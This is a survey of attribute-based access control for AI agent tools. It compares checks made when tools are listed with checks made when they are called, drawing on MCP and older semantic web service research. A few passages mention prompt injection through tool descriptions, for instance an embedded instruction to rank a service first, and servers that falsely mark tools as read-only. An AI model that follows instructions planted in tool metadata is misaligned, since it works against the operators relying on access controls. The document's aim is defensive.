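# Attribute-Based Access Control for AI Agent Tools and the Limits of Checks at Discovery Time

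## What are attribute-based access control, described services and agent tool permissions?

In computer security, access control determines which users and programs may do what to which resources. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) allows or denies each request by checking attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances against a policy. For example, a hospital's policy might let cardiology nurses view heart patients' records without naming any nurse or record. In the 2000s, researchers applied ABAC to web services, which are programs that other programs can call over a network, so that requesters would find only the services they were allowed to use.

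AI agents have made that arrangement relevant again. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses, step by step, which software tools to use for a task. It learns about its tools from a list of names, input formats and descriptions in ordinary prose, and several systems published in 2026 filter that list by attribute. In the older design, however, a conventional program made the requests, and it is not obvious which parts of that design still work when a language model reads the descriptions and makes the requests instead.

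### A decision computed from attributes

The usual definition of ABAC comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in a guide for federal agencies. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, define it as a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object. The method tests the attributes of the subject and the object, along with environment conditions, against a set of policies. As a function:

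permit(subject, object, action, environment) → true or false

Each attribute is a name with a value, such as department = Cardiology. The subject is whoever or whatever makes the request. The guide mostly assumes a human, but it allows for a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, which acts with the authority of a person or organisation. The object can be a file, a record, a device, a program or a service. Environment conditions are facts that don't belong to the subject or the object, such as the time of day or the current threat level.

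Inside the function sits a set of rules, usually written Π. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, write each rule as a tuple ⟨SC, OC, EC, OP⟩: conditions on the subject, conditions on the object, conditions on the environment, and the operations that the rule covers. For a policy that denies by default,

permit(s, o, a, e) = true exactly when at least one rule in Π has a in its OP, and s, o and e satisfy its SC, OC and EC.

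Their toy example is a university library. One rule lets faculty members in the science department borrow journals during open hours. A science lecturer who asks for a journal at noon meets every condition and gets it. If the lecturer asks after closing time, no rule allows the request, so it is denied.

The definitions differ on whether an operation can have attributes, which matters for tools. In the NIST guide, an operation such as "read" is a value with no attributes of its own. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a newer standard, lets an action carry properties, such as the length of the extension when a reader renews a loan. Under the NIST definition, refunds of £40 and £4,000 are the same operation unless someone records the amount as an attribute of something else.

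The guide gives the example of a rule that all nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the medical records of heart patients. When a nurse practitioner clicks on a record, the records application acts as the policy enforcement point. It holds the request and passes it to the policy decision point, which evaluates policy. The decision point fetches the relevant rules from a policy store, which administrators fill and test through a policy administration point. It gets the attributes it needs from a policy information point, which might look up the nurse's department in a staff directory and the record's type in the record's label. The decision point then returns its decision, and the enforcement point opens the record or refuses. Because the application contains no policy, the hospital can change its rules without changing the application. To save time, the system may also fetch attributes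 in advance or cache them, but the decision then rests on values that may be out of date.

The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) is an established framework with this architecture. Administrators use it to write rules about subjects, resources, actions and environments, and to specify how several rules combine into one answer. *Authorization API 1.0* specifies only the messages between the enforcement point and the decision point, and leaves the policy language open. A request must contain a subject, an action and a resource, and may contain a context. The answer is either true or false.

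Older methods base access decisions on fewer inputs. An access control list names the people who may use each object. The owner decides this before any request arrives, and the decision stands until somebody revisits it, so users tend to accumulate permissions that nobody has revoked. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as Manager or Analyst, and assigns people to those roles. Hu and colleagues treat both methods as special cases of ABAC, with access control lists using the attribute "identity" and role-based access control using the attribute "role".

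Roles become hard to manage when an access decision depends on several facts at once. Suppose a hospital wants to open certain records only to staff who are on site and have had recent privacy training. With roles alone, it needs a separate role for each combination of facts, a problem called "role explosion". Attribute-based access control lets the hospital write a single rule instead, which applies to a newly hired nurse from the first day without anyone editing it.

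Somebody has to define the attributes that ABAC uses, assign them and keep them accurate. More and Sural describe writing and maintaining ABAC rules as complex, costly and error-prone, and count this among the main obstacles to wider adoption. In the NIST guide, separate authorities vouch for separate attributes (a security office for clearances, say, and human resources for names), and an organisation can bind an object's attributes to it cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. All of this work protects the inputs to the access decision, because a decision point that is working correctly will still apply the wrong rule to a record with the wrong label.

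### Descriptions that software can reason about

An access rule about services needs a description of each service, and in the 2000s the provider supplied it. *Research on Potential Semantic Web Service Discovery Mechanisms* (Reddy and Kamath, 2013) describes how a provider published a service description in a registry, and a consumer searched the registry and used the description to call the provider. The common description format, the Web Services Description Language (WSDL), specified the messages that a service accepted and returned. The registries searched by matching keywords.

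Neither described meaning in a form that a program could use. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services* gives the example of Amazon's interface at the time, in which every input and output had the type "string". Programmers needed tutorials and sample code to use it, and no software agent could have used it on its own.

The proposed remedy was an ontology, a formal vocabulary that lists the classes of things in a domain and the relations between them, in a language that lets a program draw conclusions. If an ontology states that every refund is a payment and every payment is a financial operation, a program can infer that a refund is a financial operation. This inference from a narrower class to a broader one is called subsumption. It helps a matchmaker, the component that compares a request with the published descriptions and returns candidates, find services whose providers used different words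 from the requester's.

*OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) applied the idea to services themselves. It is an ontology that describes what a service does through its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. In its example, a seller takes a credit card number and expiry date as inputs and returns a receipt as output. The precondition is that the card is valid, and the effect is that the seller charges it. Inputs and outputs are information passed between programs, while preconditions and effects are facts about the world outside them. WSDL had no way to describe such facts, even though the charge is presumably what the cardholder cares about.

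A full OWL-S description has a profile, a process model and a grounding. The profile advertises the service to registries and matchmakers. The process model describes how a client interacts with the service and what happens under which conditions, and the grounding adds technical details such as message formats and port numbers. The profile is therefore only for discovery. Once a client has selected a service, Martin and colleagues write, the profile is "useless", and the client uses the process model instead.

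OWL-S does not require the profile and the process model to agree. Martin and colleagues imagine a service that is advertised as a travel agent but follows a bookseller's process, so it attracts customers who want to travel and then requires ISBN numbers from them. Providers may also deliberately leave things out. For example, a bookseller might advertise buying but not browsing, to deter visitors who don't intend to pay. Martin and colleagues treat the mismatch as a practical failure that will break the interaction at some point. They leave it to the requester to verify the quality ratings that a service publishes about itself.

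Researchers also wrote access policies using ontologies of this kind, so that a matchmaker could apply the policies during its search. But the open marketplace this work anticipated did not last. IBM, Microsoft and SAP announced in January 2006 that they were closing the public registries they ran, though companies kept using registries internally.

### How an AI agent lists and calls tools

Agents now find their tools much more simply. The main open standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications use to list and call tools on servers. When its maintainers released the July 2026 revision, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

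In the architecture overview from Model Context Protocol (2026), the AI application is the host, and it keeps a separate client connection to each server. A server might offer access to the local file system, a database or an error-tracking platform. One use of a tool then runs as follows:

1. The application sends a tools/list request to each server and receives an array of tool definitions.
2. It merges the arrays into one registry and makes that registry available to the language model, normally by placing the definitions in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers.
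3. The model proposes a call, which consists of a tool name and arguments.
4. The application intercepts the proposal and sends it to the right server as a tools/call request. The server runs the tool, and the application puts the result back into the conversation.

The model only produces a structured request. Ordinary software decides what to do with the request, and that software is an obvious place for an enforcement point.

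A tool definition has few fields. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Tools* (2026) lists a name, an optional display title, a description, an input schema, an optional output schema, icons, and optional annotations, which are hints about behaviour such as "read-only". Its standard example, get_weather, has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and one required input, a string named location, described as "City name or zip code".

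So the type is again just a string, as in Amazon's old interface, and the meaning is in the prose. A language model can usually fill in the field correctly on the first attempt, whereas a WSDL client couldn't use the prose at all. But apart from hints in its annotations, MCP has no counterpart to the preconditions and effects of OWL-S. If a tool charges a card, the description is the only place where its author can say so.

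The protocol specifies little about permissions by design. Metere (2026) observes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that the application gets its list of tools from the server itself and typically exposes all of them to the model. Metere's project began with an agent that needed Google's mail server for ordinary work. Connecting it in the obvious way would have given the model everything the server offered, including any tool for deleting every message. Metere therefore separates the decision to admit a server from the decision to allow each of its tools.

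The specification requires servers to validate inputs and implement "proper access controls", but leaves the form of those controls to the implementer. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

### Discovery time and invocation time

Discovery time is when a requester learns which services or tools exist, and invocation time is when a particular call, with its arguments, is about to run. The MCP specification shows them as separate stages, with the model selecting a tool in between. The gap can be long because a server may let clients reuse its tool list for a set time (five minutes in the specification's example), and an agent may read a lot of other material before it calls a tool.

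ABAC can govern both discovering a tool and calling it, since Hu and colleagues include discovering, reading and executing an object among the operations that a policy may restrict. At discovery time, the decision point can test only the requester, the tool and the circumstances, because there are no arguments yet. Gazitt and colleagues build the same distinction into their standard. An evaluation request checks whether one subject may perform one action on one resource, while a search request is for a list, such as all the resources on which a subject could perform that action.

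A check at discovery time leaves a tool off the list, so the model never sees its description and has no reason to plan to use it. A check at invocation time can refuse a call even when the tool is on the list. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server tailor its list to the caller's authorisation, but an unlisted tool may still run if somebody sends its name in a tools/call request and the server doesn't check authorisation again at invocation.

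*Prompts Don't Protect* and *AgentGuard*, both from May 2026, place their checks differently. *Prompts Don't Protect* puts a proxy between agents and tools. An administrator tags each tool with attributes such as "payments" or "analytics", each agent carries a signed token that states its role, and the proxy returns only the tools that match. It repeats the check on every call, in case the model has invented a tool name or picked one up from hostile text. *AgentGuard* focuses on the call. Its client intercepts each tool call and sends the context to a server, which decides by fixed rules, with the help of a language model, or by asking a person. The client then enforces the decision. This design closely follows the NIST guide, with the client as the enforcement point and the server as the decision point.

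The July 2026 revision of MCP adds the tool name to a header in HTTP requests, so a gateway can authorise a call by tool name at invocation without reading the message body. The arguments stay in the body, and only those the server has marked are also copied into headers.

### A refund for order 1841

A small example helps compare these designs. A shop asks its AI support agent to refund order 1841, for £40, and email the customer. The shop's registry holds 12 tools, and its policy lets the "support" role use five of them: read_order, create_refund, send_email, search_customers and read_attachments. The task needs only the first three, so the agent has access to two tools it doesn't need for this task even when the policy works perfectly.

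For create_refund, the inputs to the permit function look like this at the two moments:

| | Discovery time | Invocation time |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent, role "support" | The agent, role "support" |
| Object | The tool create_refund | The tool create_refund and order 1841 |
| Action | See the tool | Call it, with an amount of £40 |
| Environment | When the application requests the list | When the call is about to run, after the agent has read the order |

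The shop's aim is what security engineers call least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that the current task needs. In the draft NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to achieve this for agents, and note that it may not be possible to predict an agent's actions fully at deployment. The standards they list for consideration include both MCP and Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard. Combining the two is plausible, but it is still unclear how much of the older design would carry over, and when the shop can rely on a decision that its software made at discovery time.

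Attribute-based access control could carry over to agent tools in several senses, and a design may achieve one without the others. The architecture carries over if an enforcement point can sit between the model and every tool, and the decision point behind it can obtain the attributes it needs. The policy language carries over if it is expressive enough for rules about roles and classes of tools to select exactly the three tools that the refund requires.

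The older designs often left their trust assumptions unstated. A matchmaker relied on providers to describe their services accurately and on authorities to assign attributes correctly. It also relied on the requesting program to use a description only to choose a service. These assumptions may not hold for agent tools, because strangers can run the tool servers and the model takes in every description as text.

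The designs also differ in what the shop can conclude from a passed check. In the older design, a filter ensured that a requester would find only services it was entitled to use. Before a create_refund call runs, the shop needs to know something narrower: that the agent may make that specific call, on that order and for that amount.

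## How did semantic web services decide access during discovery?

Gondara (2011), in *Access Control Mechanisms for Semantic Web Services*, argues that a matchmaker should apply access policies during its search because nobody can control access safely in an open, constantly changing web of services unless discovery considers access. Gondara surveyed other people's designs and did not test this claim, so it rests on the designers' stated reasons.

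One reason to check access during discovery is to avoid returning useless matches. Patterson (2006) argues in *Security and Authorization Issues in HL7 Electronic Health Records* that more precise discovery may be of little use if requesters aren't allowed to call the services it finds.

Another reason concerns plans that combine several services. Agarwal, Sprick and Wortmann, in *Composing Access Control Policies for Semantic Web Services*, wanted users to be able to check before running a plan whether they met the conditions of every step. In their example, one service enrols a customer in Greenpeace and a second sells electricity contracts, some of them only to Greenpeace members. The electricity seller later adds a minimum age of 18. Even if both providers apply their policies correctly, a 17-year-old who runs the two services in sequence without checking will join Greenpeace and then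 be unable to get the contract.

Cases like this are probably the best support for Gondara's use of "safely". For a single service, the claim looks too strong, because a provider that checks every call will refuse an ineligible requester who finds the service, and the requester loses only some time.

Gondara also drew six requirements from the literature. An access control mechanism should:

- work for composite services, which call other services, as well as for single ones
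- handle complex policies, including those that depend on the values a user enters
- take account of relations between concepts
- use policies about the properties of the parties, such as age or reputation
- consider credentials that a user receives while a service is running, and keep users' credentials confidential
- let people gain access without registering or revealing who they are

Gondara found no mechanism that met all six and proposed running two matching processes in parallel, one for what a service does and one for who may use it.

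### A rule that applies to services it doesn't name

The requirement about relations between concepts is where ontologies contribute most. Consider a company with an ontology of services, a policy for trainees and a matchmaker that can reason about both. The matchmaker has four statements:

1. Every RefundService is a PaymentService (from the ontology).
2. No trainee may use a PaymentService (from the policy).
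3. The service refund_eu is a RefundService (from its provider's description).
4. Ana is a trainee (from Ana's credentials).

In logical notation, the first two are

RefundService ⊑ PaymentService

Trainee(x) ∧ PaymentService(y) → forbidden(x, y)

From statements 1 and 3, the reasoner derives that refund_eu is a PaymentService. Statements 2 and 4 then give forbidden(Ana, refund_eu), and the matchmaker leaves refund_eu out of Ana's results. The policy never mentions refunds, but the ban will also apply to any refund service that another provider registers later, without any change to the policy.

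Permissions spread in the same way. If finance staff may use any PaymentService, and somebody adds PayrollService to the ontology as a kind of PaymentService, finance staff gain access to payroll. Anyone who can edit the ontology can therefore change who has access to what. Gondara, drawing on Qin and Atluri (2003), warns that a system which treats each concept separately can expose information or withhold it from people entitled to it.

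The derivation also depends on statement 3 being accurate. If the provider had registered refund_eu as an OrderAdjustmentService, and nobody had linked that class to payments, the reasoner could not have inferred that refund_eu should be withheld.

*Security for DAML Web Services* (Denker, Kagal and colleagues, 2003) applied subsumption to credentials. In its ontology, an X.509 certificate, a common format for digital identity documents, is a kind of certificate, and a certificate is a kind of credential. An agent with an X.509 certificate therefore qualifies for a service that accepts any certificate. But an agent that registers only "some certificate" does not match a service that requires an X.509 certificate, even if it has one. Denker and colleagues thought being vague could be useful, because an agent might want to establish some trust before it reveals exactly which credentials it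 holds.

### Matchmakers that tested policies

Denker and colleagues built a system that worked in two stages. A matchmaker first found the services with the right function, such as travel booking. A security reasoner then kept those whose security capabilities met the agent's requirements and whose own requirements the agent could meet. The reasoner mostly checked coarse properties, such as whether a service offers encryption or which kind of login it accepts.

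Kagal, Paolucci and colleagues (2004), in *Authorization and Privacy for Semantic Web Services*, extended this to full policies. They added a property called policyEnforced to OWL-S, so that a provider could link a policy to a service's profile. They wrote the policies in Rei, a language for rights, prohibitions and obligations. In their example, a scientist wants an online service to process experimental data, and the service admits only people who share a project with its provider. Discovery then runs as follows:

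1. The matchmaker finds a service that does the required computation.
2. It extracts the authorisation policy from the service's description.
3. It gathers the relevant information about the scientist, including current projects, and sends this to the Rei reasoner with the policy.
4. The reasoner tests whether the scientist and the provider have a project in common. If they do, the matchmaker can return the service. If not, it moves on to the next one.

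The scientist has policies too. One prohibits any service whose outputs include information about a person, and another allows personal information to be sent only if it is encrypted. The matchmaker checks each service against these policies similarly, so a match requires each side to satisfy the other's policies.

Kagal and colleagues wrote that a provider can declare policies in the profile used for discovery, but that the process model, which governs the actual interaction, should enforce them. They extended the software that carries out OWL-S calls so that it encrypts and signs messages as the annotations require. They also outlined a way for requesters to catch a provider that breaks its own policies. The requester would look for contradictions between the published policies and the provider's technical message specifications, such as a promise of encryption and a message format that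 has none. This would expose some broken promises about encryption, but not what a provider does with the data afterwards.

All of this requires the matchmaker to learn a lot about both parties. For this reason, *Trust Negotiation for Semantic Web Services* compares registry designs by what each makes available to the matchmaker. It proposes a distributed registry in which the matching process determines at discovery time whether the requester and provider could establish enough trust to deal with each other.

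### Policies that depend on inputs and on other services

In the example from Agarwal and colleagues, the electricity seller's service takes two inputs, a delivery address and a notice period of either one month or three. Only customers outside a certain region who want one month's notice must prove that they belong to Greenpeace. So there is no single answer to whether a customer may use the service until the customer has chosen an address and a notice period.

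Agarwal and colleagues attached permissions to parts of a service. They built on DAML-S, the predecessor of OWL-S, in which a service can have conditional outputs, which are results it delivers only under stated conditions. A policy is a set of triples (s, o, a), where s is a property that the user can prove, o is the service and a is one of its conditional outputs. Software can use such a policy to work out in advance, for example, that a customer qualifies for a three-month contract but not for a one-month contract in another region.

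This works well when there are a few cases and the provider knows them beforehand. An approval limit on refunds would be harder to express, since the provider would have to divide the amounts into bands and describe each band as a separate output.

Agarwal and colleagues gave rules for computing a composite service's policy from the policies of its component services. Here Π(w) is the policy of service w, "&" means the user must satisfy both policies, and "+" means satisfying either is enough.

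| How the services combine | Policy of the composite service |
|---|---|
| w1, then w2 | Π(w1) & Π(w2) |
| w1 and w2 in parallel | Π(w1) & Π(w2) |
| A choice of w1 or w2 | Π(w1) + Π(w2) |
| w1 repeated | Π(w1) |

Providers change their policies without telling each other, so the composite policy contains placeholders for the component policies instead of copies. The system fills in each component's current policy when somebody asks to use the composite service. If the electricity seller has added an age limit in the meantime, the composite policy includes it.

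The order of the steps also matters. The second service requires Greenpeace membership, but the first service supplies it, so the customer doesn't need it at the start. The composite service can pass the new credential along. On its own, the rule for sequences would require membership before the first step, and Agarwal and colleagues do not work out how to remove a condition that an earlier step will satisfy.

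They listed several other ways a chain of services can undermine an earlier access decision. A credential may be valid when the composite service checks it but expire before a later step runs. Some credentials should work only once, like loyalty points that a reader exchanges for magazine articles. A composite service that holds a user's credentials might also reuse them without the user's knowledge. A complete framework must handle all of these cases, but the published rules do not handle all of them. For example, the rules assume that using a credential doesn't consume it.

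Agarwal and colleagues proposed implementing the policies with SPKI/SDSI, a system of signed certificates that works without a central authority. Each provider decides whose certificates to trust and keeps an access control list. Each entry in the list states which properties a user must prove, which function they give access to, whether the user may delegate that right, and how long the entry is valid. A provider evaluating a composite policy has to request the current policies from the component providers. Agarwal and colleagues had not yet considered how to protect that exchange.

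Researchers on semantic web services had recognised by the mid-2000s that an access decision can depend on input values and on the services that run before it. In 2011, Gondara restated both points as requirements for a new mechanism.

### Where the reasoner sits in an ABAC system

Later designs added ontologies to the standard ABAC architecture of decision and enforcement points. These designs differ in how much work the reasoner does.

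*Reasoning with semantics-aware access control policies for geospatial web services* (Alam, Subbiah and colleagues, 2006) addressed systems that combine map and location data from several sources. According to Gondara, its framework could reason about policy both at the service discovery point and at the resource enforcement point. In the trainee example, if both points use the same ontology, the enforcement point can also recognise refund_eu as a payment service and will refuse a trainee who got the address without using discovery.

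*A Semantic-Aware Attribute-Based Access Control Model for Web Services* (Shen, 2009) uses three existing technologies. The Web Ontology Language (OWL) describes users and resources, and XACML expresses the access policy. Shibboleth, a system organisations use to share information about their users, controls the disclosure of sensitive attributes. Shen managed the ontology separately from access. In the trainee example, the statement that refunds are payments would go into the OWL ontology, and the ban on payments would go into an XACML policy.

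*Representing attribute based access control policies in OWL* (2016) puts the models, data and security policies in OWL, an ontology language. A reasoner called EYE then deduces whether to grant each requested action. This avoids translating between two languages, but it limits the policy to what OWL and the reasoner can express.

Drozdowicz, Ganzha and Paprzycki (2020), in *Semantic Access Control for Privacy Management of Personal Sensing in Smart Cities*, kept XACML, partly because it has mature tools for resolving conflicts between rules. They put the reasoner in the policy information point, so when the decision point needs a value that the request doesn't contain, the reasoner can infer it from the ontology.

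In one example, Sally records her exercise on a smartphone and will let the city's health centre see only her monthly distance totals. The health centre asks for her "training metrics". The system uses the ontology to find every record in that class and its subclasses, which include step counts, distances and aggregate figures, and then decides access to each record separately.

In a second example, the police ask for Sally's location on the night of a crime. The policy lets them see only positions within one kilometre of the crime and within an hour before or after it. Drozdowicz and colleagues note that such conditions would be hard to define for a typical OWL reasoner, so they wrote this policy in XACML with a geographic extension. The reasoner supplies the time and place of each record, and the decision point compares them with those of the crime. Monetary limits seem to require dividing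 the work in the same way, since an ontology is good at establishing that a refund is a payment but less suited to adding up the day's refunds.

### When a description leaves something out

OWL follows the open-world assumption, under which anything nobody has stated is unknown. Databases usually follow the closed-world assumption, under which it is false. If the staff table has no row for Ana, the software treats Ana as someone who doesn't work there. The open-world assumption suits the web, where no source is complete, but it causes trouble in access control.

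Suppose a provider describes a service called stock_sync by its inputs and outputs, and doesn't mention that it overwrites stock levels. The reasoner cannot derive that stock_sync writes data. It can't derive that the service is read-only either, because that would take a statement that rules out writing, such as "this service has no effects other than reading". What happens to a trainee who searches for the service depends on how the company phrased its policy:

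| Policy for trainees | Described as writing data | Described as read-only | No statement about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid services that write data, allow the rest | Withheld | Listed | Listed |
| Allow services that are read-only, forbid the rest | Withheld | Listed | Withheld |

The two policies give the same result for every fully described service and differ only when a description is incomplete. Under the first policy, a provider can get a service past the filter by leaving a line out of its description.

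The scientist's privacy policy in Kagal and colleagues' work is of the first kind. It prohibits services whose declared outputs describe a person, so a service that returns personal information without declaring it would pass.

Friesen and Feng (2006) use a matching test that is even more lenient towards missing statements in *A Model for Automatic Matching of Security Requirements During Semantic Web Service Discovery*. They call two policies compatible if Policy1 ⊓ Policy2 is satisfiable, meaning that both can hold without contradiction. Omitting a statement can never cause a policy to fail this test, because it removes a possible source of contradiction. A party that cannot provide encryption therefore has to declare this explicitly. If it places no restriction on encryption, the reasoner assumes it can support every kind in the ontology.

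In Friesen and Feng's worked example, the requester can handle two signature algorithms, RSA and ECDSA, and the provider can handle RSA and DSA. Both can handle RSA, but the provider's certificate uses DSA, so the requester cannot verify it. Friesen and Feng therefore compare what each party requires with what the other supports. The reasoner can detect the conflict only if the ontology also states that DSA is different from RSA and ECDSA. Otherwise, the reasoner must allow that they might overlap.

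A lenient test for choosing an encryption method does little harm, because if the two sides are incompatible, their communication will soon fail. A lenient test for authorisation is riskier, because a call that should have failed may succeed. Friesen and Feng left authorisation for later work.

The usual remedy is to require positive proof and refuse access without it. Patterson's annotations list who may use a service, and everyone else is implicitly denied. In the system by Drozdowicz and colleagues, Sally's preferences define a class of permitted requests, and the policy grants access only when the reasoner can place a request in that class. The reasoner still makes the open-world assumption, and only the final access decision treats missing proof as a refusal. The drawback is that a harmless service with a sparse description will be missing from the results until somebody completes the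 description.

### How accurate was the filtering?

The evidence for these designs is mostly prototypes and worked examples. Denker and colleagues connected their reasoner to an existing matchmaker, Kagal and colleagues did the same with Rei, and Friesen and Feng tested their model with standard ontology tools. Drozdowicz and colleagues worked through Sally's two scenarios without measuring speed or error rates. This work shows that software could carry out the reasoning, but not how often it would reach the right answer with descriptions from many independent providers.

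Patterson does give an error rate, for a system that predicts which healthcare services a requester will be allowed to use. In simplified form, the provider's decision is a function

authorise(UA, S, O, P1, …, Pk) → 0 or 1

where S is the service, O the operation and P1 to Pk its parameters. UA is the assignment of users to roles in a shared ontology. The requester doesn't have the provider's version of these assignments. It has only its own mapping from its staff to the ontology, UA′, and computes the same function with that. Two hospitals may map the same job differently, which is why Patterson calls the result a prediction.

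In the main example, an emergency room physician at St. Francis Hospital looks for a service that admits physicians who work in health services. The system searches the ontology for a path between the requester's attributes and the service's conditions. It finds that an emergency room physician is a physician, that St. Francis is a hospital, and that hospitals are healthcare organisations, which provide health services. If it finds no path, it compares the names and relationships of the two job titles, and treats them as equivalent if their similarity score is at least 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

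Patterson tested this with three fictitious companies that stored medical records and offered three operations each. When both sides' terms were in the same ontology, the system found every path. It made mistakes when two organisations used different job titles. It matched "Emergency Physician" with "Emergency Room Physician" but not "Interventional Physician" with "Interventional Radiologist", which Patterson regards as the same job. It also wrongly matched a nurse anaesthetist with a surgical nurse, because the surgical nurse shared two of the anaesthetist's three relationships in the ontology. Overall, about 20% of the predictions were wrong.

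That figure comes from a small test in an unusually standardised field, and Patterson expected lower accuracy in less standardised ones. Patterson also wrote the annotations, so the test didn't include careless or dishonest providers.

A missed match hides a service from someone who could have used it, while a false match lists a service that the requester is not allowed to use. False matches matter little in Patterson's design because the provider makes its own decision when the call arrives. If the filter were the only control, a false match would give the nurse anaesthetist access to a service reserved for surgical nurses.

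### Four assumptions behind the designs

The older designs relied on providers to describe their services honestly. Kagal and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that being "explicit and honest" about its policies is in a provider's own interest. A provider that advertises a policy it doesn't enforce will lose the customers who dislike the policy and the trust of those who discover that it isn't enforced. This argument is reasonable for businesses that want repeat customers, but it is much weaker for somebody who sets up a service to steal data once.

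They also relied on a matchmaker that treats descriptions as data. Denker and colleagues state that they assume the matchmaker is trusted, but no one seems to have thought it necessary to add that it wouldn't follow instructions in the descriptions. The sample profile in Kagal and colleagues shows why. It contains an English sentence, "This data computation service requires authorization", and a machine-readable link to the policy, and only the link affects the reasoner. A provider could have replaced the sentence with an instruction to rank this service first without affecting the reasoner, but a language model that reads the same field might well follow the instruction.

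A third assumption was that the requester's credentials and aims stay the same between discovery and use. In the system by Denker and colleagues, an agent fills in a template with the service it wants and the security capabilities it has, and the matchmaker takes both as given. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for credentials that expire, run out or arrive halfway through a plan. They did not consider a requester whose goal changes because of something it reads along the way, and conventional programs had little opportunity to change goals like this.

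Finally, the designs that discuss enforcement expected a second check after discovery. In Patterson, the most explicit of these, the annotations aid discovery but do not enforce access control, and the provider authenticates and authorises each caller by whatever method it likes. This second check limits the damage when one of the designs' other assumptions fails, because the provider can still reject a requester that discovery let through on a false match, an expired credential or an incomplete description. The check cannot protect a requester from a provider that lied about its service.

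## Who describes the tools, and can the description be believed?

An access rule such as "support agents may not use payment tools" works only if the software applying it can identify which tools make payments. In the older designs, providers classified their services in a shared ontology. MCP has no shared classification, so a policy must rely on what each server publishes about its own tools or on attributes that someone else adds.

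### What an MCP tool definition declares

A tool definition consists mainly of a schema and prose. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 locally run servers at random from the official MCP registry, of which 195 started. None of their 2,766 tools had a fatal schema error. But a schema describes only the form of a tool's arguments. If create_refund takes an order number and an amount, a tool that charges the customer could have the same schema.

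Tool authors rarely discuss risk in their prose descriptions, although the format allows it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 1,856 tools and classifies only 7% of their descriptions, and less than 2% of their descriptions of individual parameters, as security-aware.

The parts of a definition that most resemble ABAC attributes are the annotations. Since March 2025, MCP has had four behavioural hints, each of them true or false:

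| Hint | Question it answers | Value to assume if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false |
| destructiveHint | If the tool changes things, are the changes destructive, as opposed to additive? | true |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | false |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool interact with external entities, as opposed to a closed domain? | true |

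Under these defaults, a client should treat a tool with no annotations as one that changes its environment, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and deals with the outside world. An ontology has no such default, so the wording of the company's policy determined whether a trainee would see `stock_sync`, the service with no statement about its effects. With MCP's defaults, `stock_sync` counts as a tool that writes data, so both wordings withhold it. If the client applies the defaults, a provider can't get a tool that writes data past the filter by omitting an annotation, and would have to make a false statement such as `readOnlyHint: true`.

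None of the four hints marks a tool as making payments or handling personal data. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) also looked in the hints for the information a program needs when a call goes wrong. Suppose the connection drops just after the shop's agent has requested a refund. If idempotentHint is true, the agent can send the request again. Otherwise, the other hints don't indicate how to find out whether the first refund went through, or how to reverse it.

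Even honest providers may disagree about what a hint means. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. MCP's maintainers contrast destructive changes with additive ones. A refund moves money, but it arguably only adds a transaction to a ledger, so one provider could reasonably set destructiveHint to true for its refund tool and another to false. A policy that forbids destructive tools would hide the first provider's tool and list the second's.

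### What an untrusted hint is worth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers published an account of how they arrived at this rule. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag that may be false. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

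The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client that applies them already assumes the worst about an unannotated tool, so `destructiveHint: true` adds no information. A hint can change that client's behaviour only by making it less cautious; for example, `readOnlyHint: true` may lead it to skip a confirmation. A malicious provider has a reason to falsify such hints, and the maintainers acknowledge that a server can claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway".

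The maintainers defend hints partly by pointing to cases where the client has other reasons to trust them. A company that runs its own servers behind a login knows who wrote the annotations and can base policy on them. For a server installed from the internet, the annotations are informational at best. The maintainers also suggest using hints as one input to a policy engine, which could apply rules such as "no destructive tools without approval". The hints would not need to be perfectly reliable if the engine compared them with other signals.

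Whether the shop's own tags protect it from false annotations depends on how the engine combines the two. If the engine hides any tool that either the provider's annotations or the shop's tags mark as destructive, a false annotation can't expose a tool that the shop has tagged correctly. If the engine instead accepts either source as proof that a tool is harmless, a single false annotation can expose a destructive tool even when the shop has tagged it correctly.

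The maintainers also distinguish a hint, which is useful even if some servers get it wrong, from a contract. They regard a proposed annotation as a contract if it is valuable only when true, and they place contracts in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime, where software can enforce them. By this test, an attribute that alone decides whether an agent may issue refunds needs to be a contract.

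Yao and colleagues estimated what users would gain if applications followed the hints and their defaults. They paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications and checked whether anything forced a human to approve each call. Under default settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval unless a tool's annotations declared it read-only or non-destructive. Users would also see many more prompts. Among tools that an automated search had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

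Hardly any applications now use annotations to decide when to ask for approval. Of the 41 applications and developer kits that Yao and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's Codex CLI did. A destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41, and 32 had no approval step by default.

### Proposals for richer annotations

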